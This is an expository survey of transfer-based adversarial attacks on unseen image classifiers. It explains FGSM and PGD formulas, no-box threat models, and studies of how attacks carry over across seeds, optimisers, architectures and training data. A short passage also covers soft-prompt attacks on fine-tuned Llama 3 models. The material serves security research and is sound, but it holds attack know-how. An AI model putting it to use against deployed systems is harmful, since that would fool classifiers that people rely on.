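# Attacks on unseen models using only knowledge of their training data

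## Attacking a model without seeing it: terms and assumptions

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bus" or "lorry". An outsider can try to attack a classifier knowing only roughly which pictures it was trained on, without having a copy of it or being able to send it pictures to see what labels come back. The outsider collects similar pictures, trains a stand-in classifier on them, and finds small changes to a picture that make the stand-in label it wrongly. The outsider then presents the changed picture to the hidden classifier, which sometimes labels it wrongly too.

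The *victim model* is the hidden classifier under attack, and the *surrogate model* is the stand-in that the attacker uses to compute adversarial examples. An *adversarial example* is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. It *transfers* if it works on a second model as well as on the one used to compute it. A *no-box attack* is made without any access to the victim's weights or outputs, though researchers disagree about how much data the attacker may have. A *data-based transfer attack* is a no-box attack whose surrogate is trained on data resembling the victim's training data.

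An organisation that keeps its model's weights secret and doesn't let outsiders query it is relying on secrecy for protection. Secrecy protects the model much less if its weak spots come mainly from the training data rather than from its particular weights, because an outsider who can guess or download similar data already has a good part of what an attack needs.

### Computing the altered picture

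A classifier has a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, written as θ. It takes in a picture x as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1 and gives every label a score. The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how poorly those scores match the correct label y, so it is small when y gets a high score. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss over many labelled pictures.

The nudges come from the gradient, which is a list of slopes. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as one number increases and all the others stay put. Training uses the slopes for the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and takes the slopes for the pixels, written ∇ₓL, which show for every pixel whether brightening it would push the loss up or down. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast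 gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, the *perturbation budget*: up if brightening raises the loss, down if darkening does.

A toy classifier with four input pixels and two labels illustrates the arithmetic. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. A positive total means "bus" and a negative one means "lorry". To raise the loss on a picture of a bus, the attacker lowers the total by changing each pixel in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. The budget here is 0.1.

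| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Victim's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 (bus) |
| Victim's weights | 1 | −2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | |
| Picture after a step with the victim's gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.20 (lorry) |
| Surrogate's weights | 0.5 | −2 | 1 | 0.2 | |
| Picture after a step with the surrogate's gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.10 (lorry) |

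With the victim's own weights, the total falls by 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 1.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The outsider has only the surrogate, whose weights differ from the victim's in three places and have the wrong sign for pixel 4. The outsider therefore changes that pixel in the wrong direction, which offsets part of the drop. The victim's total still falls below zero because the two models' weights have the same sign for each of the other three pixels.

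A change of 0.1 to every pixel is visible, but much smaller changes can fool a model on real pictures because they have far more pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that with n input values and an average weight of size m, the total shifts by ε × m × n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so an average weight of 0.01 and a budget of 2/255 (two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness) shift the total by about 11.8. Random noise of the same size would typically shift it by about 0.03, because it mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same reasoning to hold. Their logistic regression model, which is a weighted sum, had a 1.6% error rate when telling handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised it to 99%. A deeper network sorting all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of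 its adversarial examples at the same budget.

One large step can overshoot, since the slopes change as the picture changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the size of one step, and the projection Π returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, ten steps in one direction would move a pixel by 20/255, but the projection limits the change to 8/255. Many papers use a nearly identical procedure under the name I-FGSM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around the same picture and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

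That conjecture concerns the surrogate, the model whose gradient the attacker holds. Success on a surrogate is a poor guide to success on a victim, as Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) found in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, a survey that includes new experiments ("SoK" stands for systematisation of knowledge). Their attacks fooled the surrogates on nearly every image almost immediately, while success on the victim was still low and kept rising for many more steps. One method went from under 20% to nearly 80% success on the victim just by running longer.

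### Degrees of access, and what "no-box" means

In the *white-box* case, the attacker has full access to the victim model, including its weights, and computes the gradient directly. An attacker who can only send queries has to infer the gradient from the replies. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) does this by shifting a single pixel value slightly up and down and comparing the resulting scores. This method works without a surrogate but needs many queries. One full gradient for Inception-v3, a standard image classifier with 268,203 input values, takes 536,406 queries, and the paper is largely about reducing that number.

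An attacker who has no access to the victim model's weights and cannot query it has to build or borrow a surrogate model, and such attackers differ mainly in the data used to train the surrogate. It may have been trained on the victim's own data set, a separate but similar one, or a handful of images. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) divides an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Its black-box attacker knows only the features (for images, the pixels), cannot query the victim, and gathers a substitute data set that "ideally" comes from the same distribution as the victim's.

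Chen and colleagues coined "no-box" in the *ZOO* paper for an attacker who has harmless pictures with their labels but may not query the victim. They did not say how many pictures, and two papers from 2020 made very different assumptions, the first more generous to the attacker. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, use "NoBox" as short for "non-interactive blackBox". Their attacker knows a family of models that includes the victim, such as a type of network architecture, and holds a reference data set similar to the victim's training data, for example one from the same distribution. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, deny the attacker both large-scale training data and models trained on such data. They allow at most 20 pictures per surrogate model, so few that they had to devise new ways of training one.

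In *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that the attacker should have only a small number of images. An attacker with as many images as the victim's training set could train a surrogate much like the victim, which would make the ban on using the victim's own data meaningless. This reasoning assumes that similar data yield similar models, at least in the respects that matter for transfer. Data-based transfer attacks depend on the same assumption, which has to be tested empirically.

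*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which the attacker may not know the victim's training set, how many labels it has or what they are. An attacker with 100,000 pictures similar to the victim's training data counts as no-box for Bose and colleagues but has far too much data for Li and colleagues. The same attacker would fail Jalwana and colleagues' standard if they had used knowledge of the victim's data or labels to collect the pictures.

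Suya and colleagues offer the most useful classification of these settings. They surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by whether the attacker can query the model, how much detail each reply gives, how much data the attacker has, and whether that data has no overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap with the victim's. The outsider described at the start cannot query the model but has plenty of data, with somewhere between partial and complete overlap. Suya and colleagues found no attack that assumed ample data with only partial or no overlap. They call this "perhaps the most relevant practical scenario", since anyone can gather roughly similar pictures from the internet but few people can sample a private collection.

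Their scheme has a drawback for questions about training data: "complete overlap" covers both an attacker who has the victim's actual data set and one who has fresh data from the same distribution. Recent work still conflates the two. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) describes an attacker who trains on "public or matched-distribution data" and never interacts with the victim, but its main surrogate is trained on the same data partition as the victims.

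All of these attackers read training data, or data like it, but none of them changes it. In *data poisoning*, the attacker tampers with the victim's training data, for instance by posting mislabelled pictures where the victim's developers will collect them, which produces a different model. An attacker who uses an adversarial example changes one input after training and leaves the model unchanged. Security researchers call this *evasion*. The two are easy to confuse because both depend on training data and because poisoning can transfer too: Demontis and colleagues study attackers who craft poisoned examples on a surrogate. The US standards agency NIST (2025) places transferability under evasion in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and gives poisoning its own class.

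### What two models can have in common

When an adversarial example transfers between two models, something they have in common presumably helped. There are four candidates.

The models may have learned from the same labelled pictures, or they may share only the process by which their pictures were collected. For example, if someone splits a data set at random into halves and trains one model on each, the two models have no picture in common, but the sources, cameras, selection rules and labellers' habits are the same. This shared process is the *training distribution*. An outsider who repeats the collection process can approximate the distribution but may not match it.

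Models may also share a *label space*, the set of answers they can give. Someone can copy a label list and collect entirely new pictures for it. Jalwana and colleagues argue that the label list itself matters, because a model learns the features it needs to tell its labels apart. They show that models with different numbers of labels respond to different regions of the same picture.

The two models may also share weights because both come from one trained network. Developers often download a public model and continue its training on a new task, which is called *fine-tuning*. Two models fine-tuned from the same public model can have different labels and different fine-tuning data and still do much of the same computation. They also share the data that trained the public model. Suya and colleagues therefore classify an attacker who downloads a surrogate by the surrogate's training data, even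 if the attacker never collected an image. To observe the effect of data alone, an experimenter has to train both models separately, each from its own random starting weights.

Most published transfer tests use models that were trained separately but share the same examples, collection process and labels. This is largely for convenience, because ready-trained classifiers are free to download and many were trained on ImageNet-1K, a public collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. A researcher can use one as the surrogate and several others as victims. The shared label list also makes scoring simple, because every victim can output the correct label for every test picture. Jalwana and colleagues tabulated earlier transfer techniques and found that nearly all had been tested on models with overlapping training data and labels. They conclude that such tests overstate what an outsider could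 achieve.

There are exceptions. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020) calls the usual arrangement "standard" transfer and adds three "strict" scenarios in which the surrogate and the victim differ in both training data and labels, in one case by 985 classes. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) uses photographs of faces to attack models that identify bird species, but its attacker also has access to the victim.

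### What the success figures measure

Researchers report the result of an attack in two main ways. *Accuracy drop* is the victim's accuracy on clean pictures minus its accuracy on the altered ones, though some papers, including Li and colleagues', report only the accuracy on the altered pictures. *Attack success rate* is the share of altered pictures on which the attack achieved its aim, usually counting only pictures that the victim classified correctly before they were altered.

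Suppose a victim labels 760 of 1,000 clean pictures correctly and 380 after the attack, and no wrong answer becomes right by accident. The accuracy drop is 38 percentage points, and the success rate is 380 out of 760, or 50%. The victim's error rate is now 62%, but 24 points of that were there before the attack. Those ordinary mistakes can be a large part of a published figure. Even with no attack, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports an "accuracy degradation" of 5.98% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 24.22% on ImageNet. The paper prints the difference from that baseline, which is the part an attack causes, in brackets.

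An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the victim gives any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack must produce the specific wrong label that the attacker chose, which is much harder. With 1,000 labels, a targeted success rate of 10% can therefore be a more serious finding than an untargeted rate of 50%.

ε limits how much an attack may change each pixel. Papers state it on a scale from 0 to 1 or in steps of 1/255, so 8/255 is about 0.03 and 16/255 about 0.06. Li and colleagues allow 0.08 and 0.1, and 0.1 is more than three times 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25, which is defensible for handwritten digits because their pixels are practically either ink or paper and people can still read the altered digits. On a colour photograph it would be a gross change. Some researchers limit the overall size of the change across the whole picture instead, and those limits can't be converted into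 per-pixel ones. Suya and colleagues found that with a large enough budget almost every attack on an ordinary, undefended classifier succeeds nearly 100% of the time, so the attacks can't be ranked. At 8/255, half their usual budget, some attacks succeeded less than 60% of the time.

A picture that fools several surrogates at once is more likely to fool the victim. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) therefore limits each attack to a single surrogate. This is one of several rules meant to avoid inflating its transfer figures.

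## Models that share training data but not weights

Training the same network twice on the same pictures with different seeds (the seed sets the random starting weights) gives two models with identical training data but different weights. Mądry and colleagues ran their transfer tests on such pairs because they thought them "likely the worst case instances for transferability". An outsider's surrogate would normally also differ from the victim in architecture, training recipe and data, so results from pairs that differ only in seed are probably near the best an outsider could achieve.

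### Same recipe, different random start

In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) gave the attacker the training algorithm, architecture and training set, but not the weights. They trained a surrogate convolutional network on MNIST, a public set of handwritten digits, and then 100 victims that differed from it only in their random initial weights. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 test images and tried all 100,000 on every victim.

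On average, an example fooled 8% of the victims, and only 2% gave the same wrong label as the surrogate. Examples made from a few of the images fooled most victims, but those made from most images fooled hardly any. The success rates of the 100 examples made from one image had a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.18 across the whole set, so success depended mostly on the source image and very little on which perturbation the attacker chose. Repeating the experiment on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, gave higher success (36% for any wrong label), but the source image mattered less, with standard deviations of 0.19 within an image and 0.45 overall.

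Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker cannot tell in advance whether a particular adversarial example will work, and that people who must not fail will avoid transfer attacks. They illustrate this with a traveller trying to get past an airport's face recognition, who would not accept a 20% chance of being caught. To test how much the surrogate's seed mattered, they built matching adversarial examples on two surrogates. The two sets had the same outcome 80% of the time, but largely because both failed. When they excluded the examples that fooled no victim, agreement fell to 27%.

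This is good evidence that an attacker can't be certain of fooling an unseen model, but weaker evidence that the attacker can't predict which examples are likely to work. An attacker who knows the architecture and the training set can train 100 practice victims, as Katzir and Elovici did, and keep only the images whose examples fool nearly all of them. Few MNIST images would pass, since hardly any reached a success rate of 80%. The bigger obstacle is not knowing what kind of model the victim is. Katzir and Elovici tried the same examples on random forests trained on the same digits, which classify by a vote among many decision trees. Success rose to 74%, but its correlation with success against the convolutional networks was only 0.24, so practicing on the wrong kind of model would have helped the attacker little.

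The low averages are largely due to the attack. Katzir and Elovici used a version of HopSkipJump, which moves along the surrogate's decision boundary, where the label changes in the space of possible pictures. Its examples end up barely across that boundary, and another network's boundary is in a slightly different place, so they may not cross it. In *TREND* (2020), Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained ten networks per architecture with different seeds and tested all 90 ordered pairs, measuring what share of the examples that fooled the surrogate also fooled the victim. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. SGD and Adam are optimisers, which turn gradients into weight updates. The size of a change is its overall length across all pixels.

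| Attack | Transfer, SGD-trained | Size of change | Transfer, Adam-trained | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 89.9% | 1.41 | 98.2% | 1.43 |
| Carlini-Wagner, margin 0 | 3.9% | 0.18 | 3.1% | 0.14 |
| Carlini-Wagner, margin 30 | 82.9% | 0.99 | 25.1% | 0.27 |
| DeepFool | 5.5% | 0.41 | 3.7% | 0.28 |

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack both look for the smallest change to an input that makes a network misclassify it. Carlini-Wagner has a margin setting that makes it continue until the wrong label's score exceeds the right label's by a set amount. On the same SGD-trained networks, raising the margin from 0 to 30 increased the transfer rate from 4% to 83%, but the change to the input became more than five times as large. A low transfer rate from an attack that stops at the decision boundary is therefore weak evidence of how much two networks have in common.

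Ravikumar and colleagues found that the transfer rate hardly varied from one pair of seeds to the next, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point for PGD on ResNet-18. They conclude that initialisation has no significant effect on transfer, which is slightly broader than what they measured. The rate varied a good deal with architecture. Under the same PGD attack and with SGD, it was 59% between copies of VGG-11 and 83% between copies of VGG-11 with batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through the network.

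### Changing the input and changing the activations

Networks trained from different seeds respond similarly to an image but represent it differently internally. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) separated the similarity in responses from the difference in representations. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, differing only in seed, to about 95% accuracy. They then computed a single perturbation meant to make networks classify 20 images of one class as another chosen class, using one, three, five or seven of the networks as surrogates.

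Perturbations added to the images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that had not been used to compute them. Perturbations added to the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, worked on the surrogates but mostly failed on other networks. Those at the first layer sometimes transferred, possibly because the networks' activations have not yet diverged much there. The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If these refer to pixels on a scale of 0 to 1, they allow gross changes to a photograph, so the contrast between the two kinds of attack is more informative than the success rate of either.

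Gupta and colleagues also prove the contrast for an idealised pair of networks. Let the first compute f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ turns the picture x into H internal numbers and w is a list of H weights that combines them into one output. The second network holds the same internal numbers rotated, φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), and reads them with correspondingly rotated weights, w̃ = Qᵀw. Here Q is a rotation of the H-dimensional space, possibly with a reflection. The two rotations cancel:

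w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

The networks give the same output for every picture, including every altered picture, so any attack on the input transfers perfectly.

Now add a perturbation δ to the internal numbers. The first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). Take w = (3, 4) and δ = (−0.3, −0.4). The first output falls by 2.5. If Q is a quarter turn, Qδ is (0.4, −0.3) and the second output does not move at all. For a perturbation of fixed length, the strongest choice points along w, and the share of its effect that carries over is

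R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

which is the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated copy. If every rotation is equally likely, the rotated copy points in a uniformly random direction, and R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the mean is 0. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1 and each has the same average, so the variance is 1/H. ResNet-18 has 512 numbers in its last internal layer, and with H = 512 an internal attack keeps on average about 3.5% of its strength, and half the time pushes the victim's output the wrong way. The chance that it keeps even a fifth is under 1 in 10,000.

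The proof assumes that the two networks agree on every possible input, that their internal numbers differ by an exact rotation, and that this rotation is random and independent of both the weights and the attack. The first assumption makes the result about inputs true almost by definition, since two identical functions make identical mistakes. The proof doesn't explain why separately trained networks would behave alike, which is what their shared training data would have to explain. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. Their ten ResNets were not identical functions, so the experiment supports the claim about inputs in a case the proof doesn't cover.

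Attacks on a model's internal activations transfer better between models that share pretrained weights than between models that share only similar training data. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama 3 language model on three data sets and saved 13 versions along the way. They attacked one version with a soft prompt, a set of learned vectors placed in front of the vectors that represent the text, and the attack regularly worked on the others. Soft prompts mostly failed to transfer between language models from different developers. The activations of any two fine-tuned versions had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for the separately developed models. The soft prompts' success varied a lot from run to run, which weakens the comparison. Gupta and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why image attacks so often fail to transfer between vision-language models.

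### Optimisers and the first steps of training

BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the weak spots of two networks lined up before the networks had learned anything useful. The experiment trained pairs of networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. The two networks in each pair started from independent random weights and, in the early steps, saw batches with no picture in common. After each update, BenShmuel computed an adversarial perturbation on each network for the same test picture and measured the angle between the two perturbations.

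A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and random directions in that many dimensions are almost perpendicular. The smallest angle among 100,000 random pairs was 85°. The angle between the two untrained networks' perturbations was also nearly 90°. After a single update it was below 40°, although both networks were still at chance accuracy (50%).

BenShmuel traces this to the first layer. The two networks' first-layer weight updates pointed in related directions, about 74° apart on average versus about 89° by chance, and each network's adversarial perturbation tended to follow its first-layer weights. Updates that are large compared with the random starting weights therefore make the two networks' perturbations more alike. Adam makes such updates more likely than SGD does, because its first step changes nearly every weight by about the learning rate, however small the gradient, while SGD's step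 shrinks with the gradient. The effect may also last. When BenShmuel trained pairs of networks to tell aeroplanes from cars at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.0001, both settings reached about the same accuracy, but the angles between perturbations remained very different.

BenShmuel reports any angle above 90° as its distance from 180°, so an angle of 140° counts as 40°. Two networks whose perturbations point in nearly opposite directions therefore look aligned, though an attack on one would probably not fool the other. The angles show that the networks are related, but not that attacks transfer between them. BenShmuel also suggests that the alignment could appear on data with no pattern to learn, even random noise, but the experiments use real photographs.

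If the account is right, some of the transfer in laboratory tests comes from surrogate and victim sharing a training recipe. BenShmuel found the effect strongest when both networks had similar settings, as they do when one research group trains them with the same script. An outsider with a different recipe might do worse. Ravikumar and colleagues' optimiser tests suggest that the drop in transfer can be small. With PGD on ResNet-18, 92% of adversarial examples transferred from SGD-trained surrogates to Adam-trained victims, and 95% in the other direction. For VGG-11 the figures were 78% and 64%, both higher than between two copies trained with the same optimiser.

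With Carlini-Wagner at margin 30, the ResNet-18 figures were 88% and 15%, and Ravikumar and colleagues report a general asymmetry between the optimisers. The size of the attack's changes could also explain the gap. In the table above, they were only about a quarter as large on Adam-trained networks, presumably because those networks produce bigger scores and reach the margin sooner. The gap disappears with PGD, which uses the same budget on both.

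### Different architectures, same pictures

Attacks transfer less well when the architecture also differs. Ravikumar and colleagues compared nine architectures and found that examples made on VGG networks fooled ResNets more often than the reverse. Transfer was also markedly lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so the near-perfect rates on small images do not carry over to large ones. Victim models that reduced each colour value to one or two bits before classifying were much harder to fool, even though they had trained on the same data set.

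Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, assembled 72 models trained on ImageNet, with a standard and an adversarially trained version of each of 36 architectures. Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples to harden it. They tested how well an untargeted attack at 16/255 transferred from eight small surrogates to sixteen larger victims, all drawn from the 72 models. The table shows their averaged results and the victims' accuracy on clean images.

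| Surrogate's training | Victim's training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Adversarial | Standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Standard | Adversarial | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Adversarially trained (hardened) surrogates reduced the accuracy of both kinds of victim more than ordinary surrogates did. Awad and colleagues stress the last row, where attacks built on hardened surrogates succeed against hardened victims. Accuracy in that row is low partly because hardened models are less accurate to begin with. Hardened surrogates reduced the accuracy of both kinds of victim by almost the same amount, 51 and 52 percentage points. Hardening protected victims well against ordinary surrogates (third row) but hardly at all against hardened ones.

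Awad and colleagues attribute this to the image features the networks use. Their attribution maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced an answer, highlighted an ostrich's head, body and legs for a hardened network, but feather texture and patches of background for an ordinary one. An attack on the bird's shape would disturb any network that uses that shape. This explanation differs from the one based on non-robust features, which concerns patterns that ordinary networks learn.

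Attacks still transferred better between similar architectures. Those built on a standard DenseNet-121 surrogate cut the accuracy of its larger relative DenseNet-201 from 74.8% to 8.5%, but cut that of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, only from 83.8% to 53.1%.

Mądry and colleagues had found the opposite, that attacks transferred less between two adversarially trained networks than between two ordinary ones. The perturbation budgets may explain the disagreement. Awad and colleagues trained their models against changes of 2/255 but attacked them at 16/255, eight times as much. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that untargeted attacks at 16/255 can succeed by damaging the picture for any model, without exploiting a common weakness. Its tests use 4/255 and count only pictures that every model classified correctly beforehand.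 Adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures were still fooled by each other's adversarial examples, while attacks transferred poorly between an adversarially trained model and an ordinary one of the same architecture. The effect therefore seems real, though Awad and colleagues' table probably overstates its size.

All these comparisons hold the data set fixed. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, also varied the data set. They trained 60 classifiers to label a face as genuine or manipulated, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (general photographs or face recognition) and five training sets with different kinds of manipulation. For each factor, they compared pairs of classifiers that share it with pairs that don't, matching the other factors. The table gives the gain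 in attack success from sharing each factor, in percentage points, at 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard bundle of attacks, and the other attack is a Carlini-Wagner variant that averages over small rotations, shifts and noise so that its examples still work after such changes.

| What surrogate and victim share | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner variant |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
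| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Architecture family | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The benefit of sharing training data ranged from 3 to 19 points, depending on the attack. Most of the comparisons behind the pretraining row are between different architectures, which cannot share weights, so that row also mainly reflects shared pretraining data and a shared task. Mamede and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they cannot tell how much of a difference comes from the random seed.

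Together with the 90% transfer between differently seeded ResNets, these results show that an attacker does not need the victim's weights. They do not measure how similar the attacker's data must be to the victim's. In the seed, optimiser and architecture tests, the surrogate was trained on the victim's own data set, and BenShmuel's separate batches came from one collection. Mamede and colleagues' training sets contain different manipulations, but the genuine faces in them come from the same source.

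## Why training data alone can produce shared weaknesses

Attacks often carry over between separately trained networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace this to the training data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that predict the label well, and that a small change can reverse these patterns. A network trained for accuracy will use these faint patterns along with the visible ones. Two networks trained on similar pictures will therefore rely on many of the same patterns, and a change that reverses them will fool both.

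### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions cover two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a score for how furry the picture looks. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution D. In the formulas, E is the average over labelled pictures from D.

A feature is *ρ-useful* if it tends to agree with the label:

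E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

It is *γ-robustly useful* if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each picture:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A *useful, non-robust feature* correlates with the correct label on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can alter the pictures to make that correlation negative, so that the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training lowers the loss by using any feature that correlates with the label, whether or not an attacker can reverse the correlation.

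The definition of a fragile feature is loose. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls it vacuous, because for every robust feature one can construct a fragile function that gives the same values on all real data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their formulas allow such constructions, for example a robust feature combined with a useless fragile one. They argue that their experiments rule these cases out, because a classifier could not learn anything useful from such features.

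### Taking the fragile features out

One of those experiments removes fragile features from a training set. Ilyas and colleagues started with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. For each training picture, they adjusted the pixels of a second, randomly chosen picture until both produced nearly the same numbers in the last internal layer, which determines the classifier's answer. They gave the adjusted picture the original's label. Features that the classifier ignores still come from the random picture, so they no longer carry information about the label.

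They then trained new networks on these rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way. In the table, the attacker's limit is on the overall length of the change across the picture.

| Training pictures | Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, limit 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
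| Rebuilt from a hardened network's features | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training produced a partly robust network from one set of pictures and a defenceless one from another, so the pictures account for part of the vulnerability. Rebuilding the pictures did not remove all of the vulnerability. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, with attacks allowed to change each pixel by up to 8/255. The network trained on rebuilt pictures was 2.0% accurate under attack, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They conclude that the rebuilt pictures still contain non-robust features.

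### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

The better-known experiment keeps only the fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50, then gave every training picture a new target label. They used PGD to alter each picture slightly so that the network predicted its target label, and stored the altered picture under that label. To a person, the resulting training set looks like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

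They chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, the visible content of a picture carries almost no information about its label. The other way was a fixed rule that moves each label on by one, so that every cat is labeled "deer". The visible content is then misleading, because a network that learned from shapes would label deer as "dog" in the test. Restricted ImageNet, in the last column, groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird".

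| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels moved on by one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on either data set, so the small changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the target class. When Ilyas and colleagues made the changes with a hardened network instead, the network trained with shifted labels scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it had learned from shapes. The networks trained on changes from an ordinary network also scored 55% (random targets) and 44% (shifted labels) on a separately collected CIFAR-10 test set. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the procedure to five sets of medical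 images and finds useful fragile features there too.

One weakness of the random-target result is that some visible information about the target can leak into the altered pictures. A later analysis showed that a classifier can get a small amount of accuracy from this leakage alone. The shifted-label result is less vulnerable to this problem, because any visible feature there would lead a classifier to the wrong label.

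*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a comment on the paper, objects that the experiment is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's answers. If so, the altered pictures would pass on the quirks of one trained network and reveal little about photographs. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the new network has a different architecture, so the pictures cannot be transmitting weights. They argue that only features can pass between the networks, which is their hypothesis.

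They also tested the link to transfer directly. They trained five architectures on the shifted-label pictures made with the ResNet-50 and measured each one's accuracy on the normal test set. They then attacked ordinarily trained networks of the same five architectures with adversarial examples from the ResNet-50. The better an architecture had learned from the fragile features, the more often attacks transferred to it, including targeted ones. This is the most direct evidence that shared fragile features cause transfer, but it covers only five architectures and one surrogate. It also suggests that data alone do not determine which features a network learns, since the architectures trained on the same pictures but learned the ResNet-50's features to different degrees.

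### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran showed that an attacker can also find adversarial examples that contain nothing to learn. He attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, designing each PGD step to fool that network while keeping the predictions of ten other ResNet-18s, trained from different seeds, correct. This steers the search away from patterns the networks share. He then repeated the mislabelled-picture experiment with the resulting images, using a per-pixel budget of 8/255.

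| | Standard PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network, same target | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network trained on the examples: accuracy on correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network: accuracy on shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

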